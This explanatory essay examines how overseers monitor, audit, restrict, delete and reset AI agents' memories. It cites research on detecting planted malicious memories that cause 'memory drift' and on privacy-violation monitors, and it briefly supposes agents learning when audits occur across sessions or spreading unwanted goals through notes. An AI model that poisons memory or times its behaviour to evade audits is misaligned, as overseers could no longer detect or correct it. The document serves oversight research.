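Software can check for problems when an agent retrieves a memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved memories. If Patient B asks a question and the search returns notes about Patient A, the monitor can flag the mismatch before the agent writes anything. The system can then remove those notes, answer without memory or pass the request to a checking step.

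The monitor's recall, the share of violations it caught, was 0.970 in the medical setting and 0.984 in the registrar's office. Its precision, the share of warnings that were right, was much lower. The researchers report a score called F₁, which combines the two:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F₁ scores were 0.692 and 0.573, which imply a precision of roughly 54 and 40 per cent, so about half the warnings were false. The monitor also learned from the over-strict judge's labels, so some warnings counted as correct may have flagged harmless answers. These errors may be acceptable if a warning only makes the agent answer without its notes, but people who had to review every warning might soon stop taking them seriously.

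In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for memory drift, which they define as a misleading or malicious memory changing what an agent does. Such a memory is hard to spot from its wording. In their airline-booking example, the most suspicious-looking memory was harmless, and an ordinary-looking one caused the damage.

To test what each memory does, the researchers return the agent to a point just before it acts, remove the suspected harmful part of one memory, and let the agent continue. They compare this run with one in which the memory is unchanged. If the agent breaks a rule or fails the task only when the memory is unchanged, that memory was probably the cause. They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result.

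Doing this for every memory would be too slow while an agent is working, so the researchers use the results to train a smaller model that estimates each memory's effect before the agent acts. They tested this detector on three collections of planted memories. It caught 67, 73 and 55 per cent of the memories that caused drift, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent and a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the other memories. Claude Opus 5, given a few examples but no special training, caught 53, 56 and 40 per cent.

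The detector is better than a general-purpose model, but it would still raise many false alarms. In the hardest collection, only about 41 in every 1,000 retrieved memories caused drift. The detector would catch about 23 of those and wrongly flag about 96 others, so roughly one warning in five would be right. It also did worse without a record of what the agent had been doing, because a memory that is harmless in one task may be harmful in another. Because the test memories were planted, Pan and colleagues do not show how well the detector would find problems that build up through ordinary use.

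Overseers can also check afterwards which memories an agent used. *MemoSync* (2026) describes a tool for programmers that labels each memory given to an agent as one the agent violated, one that changed its behaviour, one it had no occasion to use, or one that had no visible effect. The tool also marks whether each label relies on the agent's own account or on a separate review of the session. A programmer can then make a memory mandatory for the next step.

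### Readable notes and hidden memory

All these checks are easier if the memory is separate from the model and people can read it. Some systems store memories as vectors, lists of numbers that let software find related material. Many also keep the original text, which people can read. If a system stores only the numbers, people can delete an entry but cannot tell directly what it contains. Learning that changes a model's weights is even harder to inspect, because one memory may affect many weights and each weight may affect many abilities.

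| What an overseer may want to do | Text notes | Vectors without text | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a memory | Directly | Only with special tools | Only with special tools |
| Delete one memory | Yes, but copies may remain | Yes, if it has its own entry | Not reliably |
| Run the model without any new memories | Detach the notes | Detach the store | Restore the earlier weights |

Experimental systems such as Hope, which learn by updating parts of the model, would therefore be harder to oversee than agents with text files, even if they learned better. Developers could restore a saved copy of the old weights, but they would lose everything the model had learned since. *Is this machine playing?* (2026), which describes an agent with separate text files for events and general knowledge, predicts that readable memory will remain useful even as context windows grow, because people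 can inspect and edit it.

People may not read an agent's notes even when they can. *What should AI forget?* (2026) warns that oversight will be hard to sustain if it relies on users continually reviewing individual memories. It argues for policies, set in advance, on what a system may remember. For instance, a hospital could bar its scheduling assistant from storing diagnoses, so that nobody would have to find and delete them later.

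Developers can also control when a new memory takes effect. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes memories that an agent can use at once from those that must first be processed further or approved. Lam and colleagues propose checking changes for consistency before storing them. Such checks can help. Das and colleagues found that screening notes roughly halved the spread of unwanted goals in their experiments. But human approval takes time, so it probably makes most sense for notes that affect permissions, money or other people's data.

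Anthropic's published rules for agent memory are mostly advice to developers. Anthropic recommends making a store read-only if the agent doesn't need to change it, because an agent that reads untrusted material might save something harmful that later sessions would trust. For the Memory tool, Anthropic reports that Claude usually refuses to store sensitive information, but it advises developers who want stronger guarantees to add their own filters. It also recommends limiting the size of files and deleting those that nobody has opened for a long time. The file system enforces the read-only setting by rejecting any attempt to write, but the filters, size limits and deletion work only if developers build them.

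Researchers have also studied these controls less than memory itself. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works and found more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it, undoing its effects or giving it up. They describe rollback (restoring an earlier state) as the rarest capability.

### Deleting, resetting and doing without

Deleting a note may not remove the information in it. An agent may already have copied a patient's diagnosis into a summary or sent an email based on it. A full deletion has to include the copies, but it cannot undo the email. Deleting a note can also change how the agent behaves in later tasks, so overseers may need to repeat some safety tests.

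Deleting an agent's memories can also hinder an investigation. Anthropic's *Memory Stores* states that after someone deletes a store, nobody can retrieve its memories or their earlier versions. That protects the people the memories describe, but it removes evidence investigators might need if the agent has caused harm. Anthropic's service lets developers redact part of the history instead, which may be enough when only one detail is private.

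A reset erases everything an agent has stored, including undetected mistakes, and returns the agent to a state that people may already have tested. Regular resets would limit the gradual build-up that Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured and the spread of values through notes, which worries Redwood Research. They would also prevent an agent from using many sessions to learn when audits occur. Overseers can still keep the record by archiving it where the agent cannot read it.

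*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends suspending changes to memory as a milder option for agents whose risks build up over time. The agent can then keep using what it has already learned while people investigate. But if an existing note is causing the problem, investigators also have to remove that note or restrict what the agent can do.

All these measures can make an agent less useful. *MedEvoEval* (2026) compared simulated doctors with and without memory as they worked through 500 patient records. On its strictest score, an agent without memory got 0.092. An agent that started with an empty memory got 0.136 on its first pass through the records and 0.342 on its third. Much of this gain may have come from seeing the same patients again. But on 200 new cases, an agent with the accumulated memory needed fewer exchanges and scored higher on a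 combined performance metric than one without memory.

Companies report benefits as well. Anthropic quotes Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, as saying that agents with memory made 97 per cent fewer errors on their first attempt, at 27 per cent lower cost. These figures come from a customer's account in a product announcement, with no explanation of how Rakuten made the comparison. In Anthropic's own test of complex searches, memory seems to have added less. Clearing old material from the context window improved results by 29 per cent on its own and by 39 per cent when combined with memory.

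How much an agent loses from a reset therefore depends on its work. An assistant that answers unrelated questions from many patients gains little from remembering them, and could leak a lot of private information if it did. A programming agent on a long project would lose much more, because it would have to rediscover what it had already tried. Developers could reset the first agent after every patient, let the second keep its notes until the project ends, and keep a separate log of each for overseers. Resets do not remove the need for other safeguards, because even agents without any memory gave 83 unsafe answers in the 855 pairs that Al-Tawaha and colleagues had a person check.
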